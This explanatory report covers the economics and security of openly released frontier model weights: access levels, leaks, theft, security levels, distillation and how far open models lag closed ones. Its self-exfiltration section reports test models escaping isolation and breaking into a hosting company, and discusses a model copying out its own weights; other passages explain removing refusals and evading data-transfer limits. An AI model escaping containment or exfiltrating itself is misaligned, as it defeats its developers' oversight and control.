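# Economic and Security Consequences of Publicly Available AGI-Level Model Weights

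## Model weights, open release and what "AGI-level" means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's architecture and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. If anyone could download the weights of such a model, this would change prices, profits, the power of companies and states, and what criminals and those who defend against them can do. Experts do not agree that any public model has reached that level, so much of the subject is extrapolation from weaker models whose weights are already public.

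### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies those lists by its weights, layer by layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The weights do not change during inference, so a copy on someone else's computer can do whatever the original can if it runs with the same software.

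A model's weights are stored as a file. In early November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when rounded to four bits each, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A single hard drive can store the smaller file, but running the model requires holding it in memory, and no consumer graphics card has nearly enough.

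Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of new examples, to give it a speciality, a language or a different manner. Less demanding variants freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that such a job takes hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), though a model of Kimi's size would need far more hardware. The original training costs much more. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours to train, about $6 million at the rental prices of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the result of that spending and pays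 only to run and modify the model.

### Degrees of access

Developers can let people use a model without sharing its weights. The table below follows the scale in the *International AI Safety Report* but adds a level for downloads limited to people the developer has approved. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
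|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one particular interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Gated download | Run and alter the weights after approval | LLaMA 1 (Meta) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
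| Weights, data and code under use restrictions | Also study the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | OLMo (AI2) |

A developer that hosts its model can give different customers different access. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

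A gated download, which gives weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, leaves the developer with much less control. The idea appears in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A single recipient can defeat the restriction by passing the file on, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Even when weights are public, a model may be so large that few people can afford to run it, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access.

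Journalists and companies often use "open source" loosely to mean any downloadable model. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that sets few conditions. For a model, the equivalent would include the training code and at least a proper account of the training data. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the data recipe it requires. Licences can also be too restrictive. Moonshot lets anyone use, alter and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that offers it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

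The difference matters to anyone who wants to audit a model's training data or reproduce the model from scratch, but much less for economics and security, because the weights and a little code are enough to run and modify a model.

### What a developer gives up

When a model runs on its developer's servers, every request passes through them. The developer can watch for misuse, slow down a suspicious user and close the account, which it can't do when someone runs a downloaded copy at home. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

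Open release also makes correction unreliable. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. The publisher of open weights can only issue a new version and hope that people switch. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people who exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

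Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Stolen weights are just as hard to recall once they circulate, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can reproduce part of a closed model's ability without anyone copying its weights.

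The loss of monitoring may be smaller for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Some users run open models on specialised hosting services, and Kapoor and colleagues note that these services can see which models they host and could cooperate with the developers. NTIA similarly expected large or heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests can be enforced. These checks weaken as the cost of running a given model falls.

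Permanence is also a large part of why legitimate users like open weights. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas users lose access to a hosted model when the provider retires it.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they screen the inputs and outputs of hosted models with filters. The filters are separate software, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. The refusals are in the weights, but further training can undo them. Removing refusals is common. A search on Hugging Face for a term that marks models without them returns more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News, though many are probably variants of the same few models. Users get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the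 developer has a chance to notice and respond.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger defence than adding safeguards later, because the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the published model still solved 81 per cent of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, about a tenth fewer than the 90.5 per cent solved by an unrestricted version, according to company figures reported by Metro Libre.

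### What counts as AGI-level

In this report, an AGI-level model is one that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled professional, with many copies running at once. Bengio and colleagues define AGI more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A model that could replace most accountants and programmers but kept failing at spatial reasoning might not meet that definition, but employers would still use it. Seger and colleagues use the term "highly capable" for models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks and often match or beat a human. Under this looser definition, one could argue that several models of 2026 already qualify.

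The working definition falls somewhere between these. It includes copies because the ease of copying is the biggest difference between a file and an expert. Unlike its best engineers, a set of weights is something a country could duplicate over a weekend, up to the number of copies its chips can run.

At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to people outside the labs are closed. According to PYMNTS, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, with 65 points. But the commentator thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 when Fable runs one step below its maximum effort.

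Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on the same index, scored 46 in late October, shortly before its weights were released. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of the weighting came from private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the change widened the gap between the best open model and the then leader, Claude Opus 5.5, from 3 points to 12. Part of the increase comes from a heavier weighting of practical agent tasks, but it also suggests that public test questions had overstated the open models' ability.

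The gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5 varies widely from test to test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Moonshot itself reported 65.7 per cent for Kimi and 66.4 for Opus. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, Artificial Analysis measured 37 per cent for Kimi and 68 for Opus. Mozilla estimated in September that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months, but that figure depends heavily on the measure used.

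It is doubtful that even the leading closed models are AGI-level. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's November flagship, surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", a narrower claim than general professional competence. thezvi finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which would be a serious weakness in a colleague. Open models have further to go. On FrontierCode 2.0, the maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes. The best score in October for a model with public weights was 28 per cent, achieved by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

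### Marginal risk

Almost any capable tool can help somebody do harm, so it is useful to know how much risk a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. In their six-step method, an analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how large the risk is without open models, assesses how well existing defences cope, gathers evidence of what the models add, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

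The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the release is compared with. Open image models make it much easier than Photoshop does to create sexual images of real people without their consent, because an amateur can use a model tuned to one person's likeness to do what once took skill. Kapoor and colleagues judge this marginal risk considerable. But if a company releases another image model no better than those already on people's laptops, the new model adds almost nothing to the existing risk.

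If analysts use only the second comparison, measuring each release against the one before, they can miss a large total increase in risk made up of small steps, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent together raise it by 63 per cent.

The choice of baseline would matter even more at AGI level. A free model that can do a skilled professional's work would add an enormous amount to what people can do with a search engine. Compared with a closed model of equal ability, it would add only the uses that the developer's refusals, monitoring and prices had prevented. It would add almost nothing if a rival had already published an equal model.

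Kapoor and colleagues tested seven published misuse studies against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. Both judgements concern models much weaker than those of late 2026. NTIA anticipated that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability.

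Marginal risk alone cannot settle a release decision because it leaves out the benefits, which could be very large for AGI-level weights. The decision requires considering who gains economically when skilled work becomes free to copy and who loses the income that its scarcity brought, together with who gains the power to do harm and whether defenders gain as much.

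## How frontier weights leave their developer

A developer can publish a model's weights on purpose, but it can also lose them through carelessness or to an employee, a foreign intelligence service or, in principle, the model itself. Competitors can copy part of a model's ability through distillation. These routes differ in who ends up with the model and whether anyone else finds out.

### Deliberate release

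Developers themselves published nearly all the capable models that the public can download. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, according to CBS News.

Some US legislators regard Chinese open-weight releases as state policy. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Beijing uses open weights to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. It cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the state funds and subsidised computing that help developers bear heavy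 losses. Commercial motives could explain much of this behaviour, since a newcomer with few foreign customers gives up little income by giving its product away. The committee also mentioned reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese companies publish their best weights today, but the government might not let them publish those of an AGI-level model.

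A developer that plans a release can prepare the model for it. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that even versions fine-tuned for harmful use did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also give auditors full access before release, or release the model to progressively larger groups.

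A thief who copies a model's weights from a developer's server may get a version that never refuses requests. Researchers who test models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. By early March the files were circulating on the open internet. Approved applicants already had copies, so the leak probably did not require breaking into Meta. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself.

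*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, describes at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral AI, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies were already sharing weights with outsiders or publishing them, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a closed developer protects its best model.

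Developers that keep their weights closed can still lose track of copies. RAND lists five settings in which an organisation may need to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of a customer that runs the model independently. An attacker needs only the least protected copy, so RAND's study covers misconfigured systems and forgotten, less secure duplicates alongside more exotic methods of attack.

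### Insiders and spies

Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and any of them could abuse it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it limits access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Outsiders can also gain inside access by bribing or extorting employees, or by planting a job applicant.

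In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). AI trade secrets don't necessarily include model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research know-how is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. But someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, which someone who learns only a training method would still have to pay.

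Intelligence services can combine these methods with tools that other attackers lack. The 2024 RAND study counts 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. A strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. The leading states have the staff to try many of them. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. AI companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

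Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen weights, since they would probably have tried to sell the files or extort the owner, but it is very little evidence that states have not. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and many sophisticated intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone notices.

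### A model that copies itself out

A model could also copy its own weights out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that they took their weights with them. According to Transformer, a highly capable model might be able to copy its weights to an outside server after such an escape.

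A model that escaped its test environment would still have to reach its own weights, which are usually on a different machine from the program through which it acts. It would then have to move a very large file out unnoticed and find hardware able to run the model. A human thief faces the same obstacles, so the same controls apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, puts protection against theft and self-exfiltration in one category, "containment".

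The main difference is that companies are giving models access to their internal systems. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. A model that writes and runs code on company systems has some of the opportunities of a trusted employee. Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get an otherwise well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government.

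### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation, and defined a security level for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, controlled access to sensitive files |
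| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, all sensitive interactions logged |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

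The higher security levels are based on the assumption that some defences will fail, so SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. These levels also make work harder, because researchers want to experiment on models and customers want answers at any hour.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain but disagreed widely about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

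The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that would have to withstand such operations. Data centres would still have to be built to meet those requirements, and *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes building protection into the hardware so that the secrecy of the weights would no longer depend on software alone.

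Some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to Bengio and colleagues. The stronger commitment corresponds to SL3, but a capable state would make stealing an AGI-level model a top priority, and defending against that requires SL5. Moving from SL3 to SL5 would take years because some of the work involves hardware supply chains and building design.

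Outside assessors have had to rely mostly on documents. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54. The scores cover much more than weight security, and they rate written commitments, so a company with strong security but a vague policy would do badly. They do show how little an outsider can verify. In July 2026, Transformer called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly".

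### File size as a defence

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not its trillions of weights. Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model described earlier, can stand in for one.

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 11.2 trillion bits, or about 1.4 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over three hours, so an intruder could finish in one evening after staff have left. At one megabit a second, it takes about 130 days, which gives the defenders many chances to notice. Storing the weights at sixteen bits each would quadruple both times.

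RAND includes hardware limits on outbound data in SL4 because a skilled intruder may already control the software that would enforce a software limit. Even an intruder who has taken over the computers cannot send out more data than the physical connection can carry.

Text takes up very little room, so a strict limit on outgoing data restricts a developer less than it seems to. A token is about four characters of English, or 32 bits, so one megabit a second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research system. A popular product needs far more. If a million people at once are each receiving ten tokens a second, the service sends out 320 megabits a second. An attacker who could use that whole connection could copy out the weights in under ten hours, and one who could use only 1 per cent of it could do so in about 40 days.

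The study reports a "heated debate" among RAND's experts over these limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that the two sides may have had different systems in mind.

Compression weakens limits on network transfers because it leaves an attacker with less data to move (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*). Those limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. At SL5, RAND therefore calls for controls on the room as well as the network, so that even people with approved access could not carry out large amounts of data.

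### Distillation

Distillation gets around all of this because developers send the model's answers to users as part of normal business. A competitor asks a closed model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it, and their terms of service forbid it.

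Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the most detailed public description, accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts, one of them with more than 20,000 at a time. The 16 million exchanges average roughly 700 per account, which one active programmer could easily reach, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts.

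Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces worked examples for a student model to imitate. Other prompts had Claude grade responses against a rubric, which produces scores that a developer can use in reinforcement learning to train a model to give higher-scoring responses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

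On 12 February OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had harvested ChatGPT's outputs, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to replicate Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

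Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the accusations because it competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, for which it presents the campaigns as a further argument. None of the three had answered publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied accusations of this kind, according to TechRadar. The agencies' advisory makes the basic claim considerably more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' logs.

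It is harder to say what makes distillation improper. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. The practice is not limited to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk acknowledged under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

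The most important uncertainty is how much distillation achieves. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data it took from others. But the number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much they contributed to a model's capabilities. Large models learn from trillions of tokens, so a few billion more are a small addition, although they may matter far more than their share if they teach the model how to reason or use tools.

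The student also needs a strong model of its own and the chips to train it. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, but its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still far behind the newest Fable on the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation evidently helps a follower keep up, but no one has used it to reproduce the original.

Developers can make distillation less rewarding. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks, and they suggest that providers vary their answers, shorten the visible reasoning or quietly switch suspected distillers to a weaker model. If a provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing why. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's plans will frighten the Chinese labs. A provider could stop distillation completely only by selling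 exclusively to customers it trusted, which is hard to reconcile with running a business.

### Public release and secret theft

Published weights can reach very different groups from stolen ones. When a company publishes weights, its rivals, criminals and foreign governments get them, but so do hospitals, universities and the people who defend computer networks. The release is also public knowledge, so security teams can test the model to see what attackers will be able to do with it. Customers can stop paying the developer for a model they now have.

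After a secret theft, one rival has the model but the public does not, so prices do not move. The developer still believes it is ahead, and its government may plan around a lead that no longer exists. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft by a key adversary could erase years of technological advantage and worsen a race between countries. As Bengio and colleagues note, the thief also works without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company with a reputation to protect. It can use the model for military purposes or for its own AI research. Its gains depend on how many copies of the model its chips can run.

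A thief has good reasons to keep stolen weights secret. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that selling public access to a stolen model would bring little profit, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Offering the model openly would also alert the owner to the theft.

A developer might struggle to prove that a model was derived from its weights. Developers can build identifying behaviour or a hidden pattern into the weights, but making these marks survive later modification is still an unsolved problem, according to Bengio and colleagues. Researchers are also working on ways to tell whether one model was fine-tuned or distilled from another.

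Distillation falls between the two cases. A company secretly collects outputs from another company's model and trains its own model on them. If it then publishes its weights, everyone gets whatever abilities it copied. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Stolen weights can also become public. The thief might publish them to destroy the developer's income, or a second thief might steal them from the first and publish them.

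## How long a closed lead lasts

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose its lead, because someone else may publish an equally good model. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests used and the criteria for counting two models as equal.

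### Measuring the lag

The usual method puts all models on one scale, such as an index that combines many tests. The analyst takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 by then, so an open model can be only a few months behind an older closed model and still score well below the current leader.

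The research institute Epoch AI measures the lag for every day rather than every release, so its average includes the waiting time between open releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

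The measured lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 had not caught up by best estimates, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that it could easily count as level under the 5 per cent rule.

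Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore support saying that open models are four months behind or that they trail by as much as OpenAI gained in eight months.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of about three months (3.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate averaged over capability levels, while the later one averaged over days, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in 2024.

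### What distorts the estimates

Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

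CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 90 per cent to Opus's 91. On PortBench, a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

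pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescaled the abilities into points. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

How far GLM-5.2 appears to lag depends heavily on the test. The Artificial Analysis index put it 3.4 months behind, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, likewise estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts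 may serve a degraded version of the model. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers.

Distillation is harder to correct for. A student model may match its teacher on the kinds of task it was trained on but do much worse on others, so the measured lag depends on whether the tests resemble the tasks used in distillation.

Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Measurements of the lag start when outsiders can first use a closed model, but its developer has had it for longer. Epoch AI also notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable models. If a company kept an AGI-level model for its own use, the measured lag might fall to zero while the company's actual lead grew.

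### Later estimates

The later figures depend on the task. Mozilla's estimate of a little over four months is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For cyber capabilities, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found four to seven months. The newest figures are from 3 December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

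It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The main weakness of this projection is that it extends a short trend that far. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

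*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how extrapolating from a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin extended the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero, which gave him the half-joking prediction in his title. He then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

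### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

In its Kimi launch announcement (2026), Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, it reported 42 per cent for K3, 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Fable 5. On a broad set of very hard exam questions, K3 scored 43.5 per cent and Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3 came first in about seven of 35 tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot wrote a few of the tests itself, and it ran models inside different agent programs, so the conditions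 were not identical.

The first independent scores were also strong. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and the twelve-week-old GPT-5.5, but noted that it hallucinated (invented facts) more often. On Arena, where users vote between models' answers, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 does real work.

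A week after the launch, British and American government testers published much weaker results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser engine, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, and they ran only a few tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the shortfall.

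K3 was ahead of the closed models at web design, about three months behind on a general index, and well behind at breaking into computers. An average lag hides such differences, which matter for judging what a particular release lets people do.

### A steady lag and a growing difference

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same in months. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, which is between the two doubling times Mozilla estimated. If *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time, the closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the open one can. With a four-month lag, that is twice as long, and with an eight-month lag, four times as long.

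If the best closed model can do an eight-hour task, the best open model can do a four-hour task, and both lengths double every four months, then a year later the models can do 64-hour and 32-hour tasks. The lag is still four months and the ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from four hours to 32, or four working days. This matters to an employer with a week-long project, which only the closed model can do, but not to one whose tasks take three hours, because the open model could do those from the start.

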